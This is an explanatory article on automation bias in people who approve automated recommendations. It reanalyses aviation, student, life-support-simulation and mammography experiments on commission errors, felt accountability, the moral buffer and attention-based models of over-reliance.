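# Approving Automated Recommendations: Commission Errors, Felt Accountability and the Moral Buffer

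## What does it mean to approve a machine's recommendation, and how can approval go wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers began to study it in aviation in the 1990s and have since looked for it in medicine, hiring and the military. It becomes a safety problem when an organisation relies on the person who approves a machine's recommendations to catch the wrong ones.

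Aviation Today (2000) reported a simple example, in which researchers gave pilots a false fire warning on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The alerting display showed an engine fire, but the pilots had five other ways to recognise a fire, and none of them indicated one. Shutting the engine down is the right response to a real fire but a serious mistake if the engine is healthy. Nearly all the pilots shut it down, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

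The alerting display is a decision aid, a system that monitors a situation and reports what is happening or recommends what to do. The pilot is the reviewer, the person who must approve or reject the machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it. Pilots would probably not describe themselves as approving anything, since in a cockpit the reviewer also carries out the action. In a hospital or a military headquarters, one person may approve the action and another carry it out.

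Approval is stricter than a right of veto, under which the machine's solution goes ahead unless someone steps in. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution, and that the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In practice, the difference between approval and veto can shrink, because a reviewer with a long queue and a few seconds per case may end up agreeing to everything.

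The standard definition of automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, borrows their wording, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Later policy writing, including *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines automation bias more loosely as over-relying on an automated system. "Over-relying" presupposes that the right amount of reliance is known. The older definition describes a behaviour, skipping the search for information, and a person can do that even when the machine is right and no harm follows.

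When the machine is wrong, the same behaviour produces two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, defines both. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automation did not announce it. A commission error happens when they act on a wrong automated recommendation, without checking it against other information or despite evidence against it. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine made a commission error. If a real fire had broken out and they had missed it because the display stayed blank, they would have made an omission error.

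Commission errors can also build up across an organisation. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, and so came to the unlikely conclusion that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

### The four outcomes of a review

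A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer approves it or rejects it.

| | The reviewer approves | The reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | The correct action goes ahead: the pilot shuts down a burning engine | A correct action is lost: the pilot leaves a burning engine running |
| The recommendation is wrong | The machine's error gets through: the pilot shuts down a healthy engine | The review has worked: the pilot keeps a healthy engine running |

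The outcome of concern is that the reviewer approves a wrong recommendation. This is a commission error only if the reviewer could have known better. If all the fire indicators had failed together, the pilot would have had no contrary evidence to find, and the wrong shutdown would not have come from a failure to check. Omission errors fall outside the table because the machine has recommended nothing, so there is nothing to review.

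People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) follows human-factors research in calling excessive reliance "misuse" and insufficient reliance "disuse", which false alarms often cause. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, pairs automation bias with "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Kahn and colleagues describe a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system in which a bias against the automation caused harm.

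A reviewer can approve a wrong recommendation or reject a right one, and can eliminate either mistake by always making the opposite decision. Rejecting everything, for example, prevents all commission errors but also blocks every correct recommendation. So a drop in commission errors is not enough to show that a training course or a new rule has improved review, since the change may only have made people more reluctant to approve. Showing improvement also requires evidence that they still approve correct recommendations.

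Better machines make the problem rarer, but they do not remove it either. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People reviewing a very reliable aid therefore see fewer wrong recommendations but are worse at catching them.

### How experimenters count commission errors

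Outside a laboratory, it is hard to know afterwards what evidence a reviewer could see or whether the machine was wrong. Experimenters therefore have the decision aid give a wrong recommendation, leave correct evidence where participants can see it, and count how often participants follow the recommendation.

In one of Skitka's experiments, eighty undergraduates did a computer task that imitated parts of flying. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched their progress across a map and monitored a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended which button to press. There were 100 events across eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them, which gave each student six chances to make an omission error. On six others, it issued a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters scored a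 commission error whenever a student followed one of these wrong directives.

The experimenters told the students that the aid was not completely reliable and that the other instruments were always 100% accurate. All the students with the aid remembered afterwards that the instruments were accurate. Because of that instruction, following the gauge was the only rational response, and following the aid against it was clearly a mistake. Otherwise, a student who followed the aid might have been making a reasonable bet that the gauge was faulty. Reviewers at work seldom get such a guarantee. Their other sources can be wrong, late or ambiguous, so siding with the machine is sometimes the better bet. The laboratory figure measures what people do when the right answer is available and they know which source to believe.

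Agreement with a correct recommendation, by contrast, does not show whether the person checked it. The aid in this experiment issued 94 directives, of which 88 were right and six were wrong. A student who compared every directive with the instruments and one who never looked at the instruments would press the same buttons on the 88 correct directives. The careful student would comply with about 94% of all directives and the careless one with 100%, differing only on the six wrong ones. When a machine is usually right, people can therefore have a high approval rate whether or not they check its recommendations.

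Total scores don't show the difference either. A student who followed every directive and did nothing else would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students with the aid averaged 88.67, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid improved overall performance, but students could have scored about as well by following it blindly, so their average is not evidence that anyone was supervising the machine.

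Later experiments use the same design with newer tools. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm that wrong suggestions did, because they also include the help that right suggestions gave.

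To isolate the harm of automation bias, an experimenter needs to know how people perform without an aid. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a test of computer alerts that warn prescribers of mistakes. Compared with having no alerts, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised errors by 86.6%, a harm that a hospital testing only correct alerts would have missed.

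A stricter measure counts only individual decisions in which a person first reaches a correct judgement and then abandons it after seeing the machine's wrong output. Goddard and colleagues proposed it in 2012, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes it. The measure excludes everyone who would have been wrong anyway. But it requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. It may therefore understate how often people go along with a machine when they see its recommendation first, as people approving recommendations usually do.

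None of these counts shows whether a person who complied had looked at the contrary evidence. A student who never looked at the gauge gets the same score as one who saw it but believed the aid instead, and telling them apart requires a different kind of experiment.

### Causing, being responsible, answering for it, and feeling that one must

Suppose the pilot shuts down the healthy engine and the flight ends badly. The false message, the pilot and whoever designed the warning system all helped to cause the outcome. An event can have many causes, and listing them does not establish who is to blame.

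Responsibility concerns who can fairly take the blame or the credit. It depends on the pilot's role and on what the pilot knew or could have learned from the other indicators. Judgements of responsibility can change even when the causes are much the same. Kahn and colleagues observe that in the United States people often hold the driver responsible for a car accident, but often blame the software when autonomous vehicles are involved. They argue that explaining the causes requires considering the system together with people's inappropriate use of it.

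Accountability, in the sense of having to answer for an outcome, is different again. It needs an audience that will want an explanation, such as an employer, a court or an experimenter. Accountability is imposed when someone tells a person that they will have to justify their decisions or performance. People can be held accountable when they are not responsible at all. The sub-postmasters, for example, had to answer in court for thefts that had not taken place. Someone who is responsible can also avoid accountability if nobody asks them to explain.

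Felt accountability is a person's belief that they must answer for a decision, whether or not anyone has told them so. An organisation cannot create it just by announcing that people are accountable. The distinction between imposed and felt accountability comes from a 1998 experiment in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would be accountable, and also recorded which pilots had an "internalized perception" of accountability. Only the internalized perception was associated with more checking and fewer errors.

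A sense of responsibility for a task is close to felt accountability, but people can have it without expecting to answer to anyone. Skitka measured something like this by asking students how far the monitoring aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Cummings argues that automation can lead operators to give up a sense of responsibility, and then accountability as well. She means a change in the operators' minds; a reviewer who feels that the machine made the decision is still responsible for approving it.

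This change may come from what she calls a moral buffer, an interface or automated recommendation that lets users distance themselves morally from their actions. She distinguishes it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-condemnation in order to do harm. Disengagement happens in the person, and the buffer is the object or procedure that makes it easier.

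### Where the concepts came from

Research on errors and research on moral distance began separately. Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center and later San Francisco State University, spent several years in the 1990s testing how people use automated aids in simulated flight. Their research included remedies early on. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) covered both automation bias and countermeasures to it, and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of participants.

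Mary Cummings came to the subject from the design of weapon controls. She proposed the idea of the moral buffer in a 2004 paper, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, and developed it in the 2006 paper while teaching aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the later paper, she combines the NASA group's results on commission errors and accountability with older research on obedience and on killing at a distance, and argues that both apply to people who operate weapons through a screen. She did not test such operators in that paper.

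## How often do people act on a wrong automated prompt?

In three aviation experiments from the 1990s, people acted on wrong automated prompts at high but very different rates. In one, 75% of crews did so. In another, nearly every pilot did, and in a third, students followed 65% of the wrong directives they were given. These figures measure different things, and the 75% may be based on only four crews.

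No comparable rate is available for real flights. Segal (1994) points out in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* that crews report incidents voluntarily, so the reports set only a lower limit on how often something happens. In one report he quotes, a cabin-altitude warning horn sounded at 35,000 feet, and the first officer began an emergency descent before the captain could silence the horn and analyse the problem. The captain complained about the lack of discussion. It is unclear from the account whether the alarm was genuine or whether the first officer had checked it, so the descent could have been a commission error or a good reaction.

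### Which engine to shut down

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied crews in a flight simulator who had to decide which engine to shut down. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used one of two electronic ones. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe two such designs, which they tested at NASA. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other detected completed items and marked them off automatically.

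The automatic checklist saves work, but it also lets the crew read the state of a system off the checklist instead of looking at the system itself. Mosier and colleagues concluded that checklists that encourage this habit discourage crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. They concluded the same about asking crews to carry out steps from memory, which involves no machine. Part of the problem may therefore be routine rather than automation. A crew following a fixed sequence has less reason to stop and look, whether the sequence comes from a screen or from memory.

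Aviation Today reports what appear to be the results, although it does not name the study. An engine was shut down by 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment and 25% of those with paper checklists. The 1992 paper probably drew on the same simulation as Degani and Palmer, who tested only twelve crews across three types of checklist. If so, about four crews used each type, and the percentages represent three crews and one crew.

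A difference that small could easily be due to chance. If four of the eight crews were going to shut the engine down whichever checklist they had, dividing the eight at random into two groups of four would still produce a gap at least this large 34 times in 70. The experiment is reasonable evidence that crews can make this error, but very weak evidence of how often they do.

### The false engine fire

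The false fire warning on the flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco comes from an experiment that Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published in 1998. The participants were pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most dials, and the simulator's displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded the pilots of the five other fire indicators as they prepared for the flight, so those who shut the engine down knew where else to look.

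Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some of the pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none of those indicators had appeared. She does not say how many pilots did so.

Mosier calls this a phantom memory and attributes it to people's tendency to see what they expect. An experienced pilot knows what an engine fire looks like on the displays, and that knowledge may fill in the missing signs. She therefore suggests that experience can work against a pilot in an electronic cockpit. The false fire message alone could not test this interpretation.

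Phantom memories also make pilots' own accounts poor evidence of whether they checked. Mosier describes a 2004 study of incident reports in which pilots facing equipment problems often mentioned checking and cross-checking indicators to reach a diagnosis. They may have done so, but in the simulator, where the experimenters knew what the displays had shown, pilots acted on one message and later recalled confirmation that had never existed. If an investigator asks a reviewer whether the other evidence supported the machine, the reviewer could sincerely give a false answer.

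The result also comes from a single, unusually serious emergency. Delay is dangerous if an engine really is on fire, so pilots may be less willing to spend time checking a fire message than a message about, say, a fuel gauge. Nearly all the pilots believed this message, but that does not show how often pilots follow wrong messages in general.

Pilots do notice conflicting information in other circumstances. In an experiment published by Mosier and colleagues in 2007, pilots whose indicators disagreed took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more often. But under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The rate of commission errors probably depends a good deal on how urgent a message seems and how long the reviewer has to respond to it.

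### Six wrong directives in an hour

In the student experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, each person in the aided group had six chances to follow a wrong directive, so the error rate can be calculated per directive as well as per person.

The eight trials lasted about 67 minutes in total and included 100 events, roughly one every 40 seconds. In 56 events, a single gauge went into its red zone and the student had to press the matching button. In another 22, three gauges went into their red zones together and the student had to press a reset button. The remaining 22 were waypoints on the map, which the student had to acknowledge with a red or a blue button. There were six wrong directives, two for each type of event, and they came about once every 11 minutes on average.

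Checking a directive was easy. The gauges and the map were on the same 14-inch screen as the aid's messages, and a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds if nobody responded. The joystick task ran without a break and needed the most constant attention, but a student only had to glance at another quarter of the screen to find out whether the aid was right.

Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Skitka gives the distribution in percentages, which correspond to the following whole numbers of students.

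| Wrong directives followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of students | 2.6% | 5.1% | 17.9% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

Students varied widely around this average. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each wrong directive, regardless of how they responded to the others, only about three would have followed all six, but nine did. Ten students followed two or fewer, where about four or five would be expected. Some students seem to have been in the habit of complying and others of checking, though nearly everyone followed at least one wrong directive.

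Cummings reports that 39 out of 40 participants made at least one commission error, but the correct figure is 38 out of 39. Although the experimenters assigned 40 students to the aided group, the percentages above only work out to whole people if the group has 39 members, and Skitka also gives 39 as the sample size for the correlations. Skitka reports that only one participant made no commission errors, and subtracting that one from the original 40 gives Cummings's number. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since both fractions are about 97%.

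The rate was similar when the group repeated the task in a follow-up with 144 students. Those given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. The average across all conditions, including pairs and students with extra training, was 3.25.

### What the aid gained and what it cost

The aid raised the students' total score, although people often cite the 65% figure as if the aid had made them worse at their task. Skitka's averages are enough to work out where the gain came from.

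| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The aid was right (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| The aid announced nothing (6 events) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| The aid was wrong (6 events) | 2.08 | 6.01, by subtraction |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it handled properly, about two fewer on those it failed to announce, and about four fewer on those where it gave a wrong directive, for a net gain of five. The unaided students' score on the wrong-directive events needs careful interpretation because they had no directive to follow and probably got full credit simply for leaving the buttons alone (the extra hundredth comes from rounding).

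These averages also resolve an inconsistency in the NASA report. The discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but the results show an average of 2.44 misses out of six, which is 59% accuracy. Only 59% makes the column add up to 88.67. Aviation Today's article on the published version also gives a miss rate of 41%, compared with 3% for students without an aid. The 65% is most likely the commission error rate, copied into the wrong sentence.

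On average, students gave about 0.13 more correct responses for each event the aid handled correctly and about 0.52 fewer for each event it failed on, a difference four times as large. If students had kept relying on the aid to the same degree, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough, because people might check more if an aid failed that often.

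The score also weights every event equally. Needlessly pressing a gauge button did no harm in the laboratory, but in flight, shutting down a healthy engine could be far worse than acknowledging a waypoint late. An aid could therefore increase the number of correct responses and still make a flight more dangerous if its rare errors affected the most important decisions.

The 65% also has no control group. For omission errors, both groups faced the same six events, and the aided students missed far more of them. But the unaided students received no directives, so they had no wrong ones to follow. The experiment therefore shows that students followed wrong prompts, but not that they did so because a machine had issued them. To show that, the experimenters would have needed a group that received the same wrong prompts from another source, such as a human colleague.

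### Which students made the errors

On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so overconfidence in it is unlikely to explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its directives were right, but the students' average guesses were 81% and 82%, respectively. They believed that about 17 of the 94 directives had been wrong, when only six were, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Knowing that the system made mistakes was evidently not enough to make them check.

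The aid's main benefit didn't seem to be a lighter workload either. Students with the aid found the experiment as difficult as students without it did, reported putting in as much effort, and did no better at joystick tracking. Among students with the aid, those who found the task easier made more commission errors. One would expect the opposite if the errors came mainly from students who felt overwhelmed.

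Errors were more closely related to how students described the aid's role. After the trials, Skitka asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Students who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors. Believing that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated with the two kinds of error at .44 and .59. One row of the correlation table is missing from the scanned report, and these pairings follow the order of the remaining rows. If the two pairs were swapped, off-loading would still correlate with commission errors at .59.

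A correlation of .66 is strong for a questionnaire item, though with only 39 students the true value could plausibly lie between about .4 and .8. The direction of cause is also unclear, because students answered the questionnaire at the end. Those who felt that the gauges were the aid's job may have stopped looking at them and so made more errors, or those who had spent an hour doing whatever the aid told them may have accurately described how they had worked.

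The students' estimates of how often the aid failed are similarly hard to interpret. Students who thought it had given more inappropriate directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −.35 for omission errors and −.44 for commission errors. Skitka describes this the other way round, as if the students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, and she finds the overall picture somewhat contradictory. But the questions asked how often the aid had failed, so students who gave higher answers thought it less reliable, and the results are not contradictory. Suspicion may have made these students check more, but it is just as likely that students who were already checking caught more of the failures and so gave higher estimates.

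### Wrong advice from newer systems

The aid in these experiments was a simple program that announced events on a screen. Interest in the problem has grown as AI systems have begun to advise people in healthcare, law and public administration. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies and still describe automation bias as a critical challenge. A single error rate for all this work would mean little because the tasks and the ways of counting errors differ.

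The 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is one of the closer parallels to the student study, since it planted wrong suggestions and tested professionals. Its results convert to error rates of about 80% for inexperienced radiologists and 55% for very experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are upper limits on the rate of commission errors, because some radiologists would have misread the image without any suggestion, and some may have given a wrong rating that differed from the one suggested.

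The students' 65% lies between the two, but the radiologists had a harder job because they had to interpret an image and had no instrument that was guaranteed to be right. However, they also had more reason to become suspicious, because wrong suggestions were far more common than wrong directives had been for the students. Many still gave the wrong rating, which suggests that the older result was not just due to bored students and a primitive display.

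Experience clearly helped the radiologists, but nearly all the airline pilots followed the false fire message despite theirs. The tasks may explain the difference. Radiologists spend years learning to read images, while the pilots had to interrupt an emergency response to look for signs that were missing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that both novices and experts show automation complacency, a related failure in which people monitor a system too little. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome this complacency.

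## Do people fail to check, or do they check and side with the machine?

Some people who follow a wrong recommendation never look at the other evidence. Others may see that evidence but give it less weight than the machine's message, a mistake known as discounting. In the experiments that best separate the two, lapses of attention caused more errors than discounting. However, some people missed the contrary evidence even while looking at it, so getting people to check is not always enough.

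### One error rate, two explanations

Let c be the share of wrong recommendations that people check, and d the share of those checked recommendations that they follow anyway. If people follow everything they don't check, then:

error rate = (1 − c) + c × d

Here, 1 − c is the share of wrong recommendations people follow without checking, and c × d is the share they follow after checking. The students in Skitka's study followed 65% of the wrong directives, and very different values of c and d can produce that figure.

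| Checked (c) | Followed after checking (d) | Error rate | Error rate if people checked everything | Error rate if nobody sided with the aid after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 70% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0% |

If students check the gauges 35% of the time (c = 35%) and always believe what they see there (d = 0), making them check every time would remove all the errors. If they check 70% of the time (c = 70%) but still follow the aid after half of those checks (d = 50%), making them check every time would leave them following half of the wrong directives. They would also need a reason to believe the gauges over the aid.

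The formula assumes that people who don't check always comply. This is nearly true of Skitka's students, who gave the right response to 94% of the correct directives and therefore seldom failed to act on one. To estimate c and d separately, an experimenter has to control what people see or record what they look at.

### Both sources in plain view

Skitka controlled what people saw by using written scenarios instead of a flying task in three studies. In one, 70 students imagined piloting an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing.

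Each student chose which engine to shut down under 18 conditions. The conditions varied how often the computer and the gauges were each right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Before choosing, students had to show that they understood what each source recommended. Skitka had in effect set c to 100%, so any bias towards the computer had to come from how students weighed the evidence.

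She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The two sources had the same range of reliabilities, so a group with no preference for either would average zero. The average was 0.01, so students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. With 70 students, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 46% and 55%. Similar studies about a car (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students) gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

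When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Skitka concluded that people do not generally discount other evidence when a machine contradicts it, and that the students in the flying task had probably failed to check.

The average could be zero even if some students favoured the computer and others favoured the gauges. Skitka found two clusters of students in the aircraft study, with scores around −0.33 and 0.33, and took them as signs of systematic preferences. But the two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 conditions. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly 0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges. So the clusters may consist largely of students who broke ties consistently and otherwise followed the more reliable source.

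These studies are good evidence against a general preference for machines, but they tested people in unusually easy conditions. The students had no joystick to control and were told in each question how reliable both sources were. A busy person who glances at a gauge may not give it the same weight as the students did.

### Action bias

In the aircraft scenario, both sources recommended shutting down an engine. In the car and reactor scenarios, one source showed a problem and the other showed that everything was normal, so students had to choose between acting and doing nothing. The computer showed the problem to some students, and the gauges showed it to the rest.

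Students in the reactor study tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one, which means students followed the computer in 68% of choices in the first case and 31% in the second. The overall average was close to zero, at 0.04, because these two effects nearly cancelled out.

This is action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing under uncertainty. Its strength depended on the risks. In the car study, students preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one. In the reactor study, they preferred to shut the reactor down in both conditions, but much more strongly when leaving it running could release radioactivity.

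Action bias makes the earlier results harder to interpret. In the flying task, the wrong directives always told students to press a button, while the gauges generally called for no action or a different one. Likewise, the false engine fire message called for a shutdown while the other indicators were normal. Someone who checked, saw the conflict and acted anyway might have done the same if a gauge had raised the alarm and the computer had been silent. The experimenters would have counted that person's response to the computer as a commission error, so part of d may have nothing to do with machines.

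The omission errors in the flying task don't have this problem. When the aid failed to announce an event, the gauges or the map still showed that action was needed, so a student who looked and preferred to act would have responded. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, which is strong evidence that they often failed to look. If they looked just as often when the aid gave a wrong directive, c was about 59%, and d must have been just over 40% to produce the observed error rate. This estimate is rough, because a directive might draw a student's attention to the gauge or make looking seem unnecessary. But it suggests that failure to check may not explain all the commission errors.

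It is also debatable whether the students' preference for action was a bias. Skitka judged their choices by which source was more reliable, but a sensible person also considers how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the car's computer warns of engine trouble and is right 50% of the time, while the gauges show no problem and are right 80% of the time. If a fault was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the chance of engine trouble is 20%. Stopping is then the better choice if ruining the engine would be more than four times as bad as a needless stop. When acting needlessly would be the worse mistake, as shutting down a healthy aircraft engine can be, the same reasoning favours doing nothing.

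### Belief in the machine's judgement

Some people may discount other evidence because they believe the machine has better judgement. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a relatively weak link between such beliefs and commission errors in their 2000 paper on accountability. They attributed automation bias to limits on how people process information rather than to a belief in the machine's authority. In the same group's earlier research, which used tasks where all the relevant information was easy to see, such beliefs had strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer against contrary evidence.

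The formula helps explain the difference. If the evidence is easy to see, c is close to 100% and nearly all the remaining errors come from d, so people's beliefs about the machine matter a great deal. If checking takes effort, more of the errors come from people who never look.

The scenario studies also made the evidence easy to see but found no general preference for the computer, possibly because they stated the reliability of each source. Without such figures, people have to rely on what they already believe about computers.

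Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "weak automation bias" for following a machine without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and "strong automation bias" for following it despite being aware of that evidence. They compare the weak form to negligence and regard the strong form as excessive deference to the machine. The distinction matters for judging blame, but applying it requires knowing what the person was aware of, which a record of what they looked at may not show.

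### Looking without taking it in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people checked before they accepted a wrong diagnosis. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm went off and a decision aid named the fault, such as a blocked valve. The student could then check the diagnosis before sending a repair order. The relevant readings were hidden until the student clicked on them, and each stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the log showed which ones the student had opened.

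In the first experiment, 42 participants had an aid and 14 did not. All 56 had passed a test on diagnosing the faults, and the experimenters had explicitly warned those with an aid to check its diagnoses. In the main part of the experiment, the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults before it got one wrong.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially difficult. Seven of the 18 had not finished checking, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

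If the 24 students who avoided the error also checked completely, then 35 of the 42 did, which gives rough estimates of 83% for c and 31% for d. Getting every student to complete the checks would then have reduced the error rate only from 43% to 31%.

The 11 students may have missed the conflicting evidence rather than discounted it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual, as if they had not noticed any conflict. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at. But the students could also have noticed the conflict and quickly dismissed it. The researchers considered the evidence inconclusive and ran a second experiment.

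This time, 88 students used the aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis, partly because half of the participants had already seen the aid fail once.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
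| Students who received a wrong diagnosis from the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Students who followed it | 18 | 11 |
| Had not checked everything necessary | 7 | 6 |
| Had checked everything but could not correctly report what they saw | Unknown | 4 |
| Had checked everything and could report the contrary evidence | Unknown | 1 |

Only one student clearly discounted the evidence, and he could not give a clear reason for his decision. Poor memory was much more common among students who had checked everything and still followed the aid than among those who rejected the wrong diagnosis. Only four of the 77 who rejected it could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

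But memory is an imperfect guide to what people noticed. Three of the four students who misreported the evidence said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had actually been much lower. They may never have taken in the real value, or they may have seen it, decided to trust the aid and then misremembered it, much as some pilots in the false-fire experiment remembered fire indicators that had never appeared. Asking people straight away makes such misremembering less likely but doesn't rule it out. The sample is also so small that one error out of 11 is compatible with discounting causing anywhere from almost none to about 40% of such errors.

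Students who looked at the evidence without taking it in fit neither category that Jovchevski and colleagues propose. Their bias was not weak, because they consulted the evidence, nor strong, because they were unaware of the conflict. Such cases also limit what an organisation can learn from records of which screens a reviewer opened. In the first experiment, these records would have shown a complete check by 11 of the 18 people who made the error.

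Some evidence points to the same problem among professionals. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, who tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator. Pilots looked at the display showing the flight management system's mode but still made errors about the mode.

Incomplete checking remained a large part of the problem and was more common when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex ones, which also required trying out control actions. The drop was greatest among students whose aid carried out the whole repair once they approved its diagnosis. Most of these students opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the control actions.

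### The attention model

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a model that explains both omission and commission errors mainly through attention.

1. A person develops a tendency to rely on the aid. The strength of this tendency depends on the person's attitudes and personality, and on how reliable the aid is and how much of the task it performs.
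2. The circumstances affect whether the person acts on that tendency. A heavy workload or a competing task, for example, leaves less attention for checking.
3. The person pays less attention to other evidence, either by consulting fewer sources or by looking at them without properly processing what they show.
4. As long as the aid is right, this does no harm. The person learns that skipping checks has no consequences and relies on the aid even more, a process called "learned carelessness".
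5. When the aid is wrong, the person fails to notice and makes an error. If they find out, they trust the aid less and check more carefully afterwards.

The second Berlin experiment supports the model's emphasis on attention, since 10 of the 11 errors appeared to involve incomplete or inattentive checks. But it is not independent confirmation, because Manzey helped develop the model and ran the experiment.

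The same experiment tested how seeing the aid fail affects people's later behaviour. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, two followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, while the others made 92.0%. Trust ratings among the students who had seen the failure gradually recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but these students kept checking, so the effect of a single failure on their behaviour lasted, at least within one session.

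The evidence for learned carelessness is weaker. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. Students also did not significantly reduce their necessary checks as the session went on. In the first experiment, they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though that may simply have been efficient. Two hours may also be too short to test the idea, since people at work can use a reliable aid for months or years before it fails.

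Later research has also challenged the view that automation bias depends on divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found the bias in people who had only one task, including reading heart traces and looking for cancer in medical images. Competing tasks may still make the problem worse.

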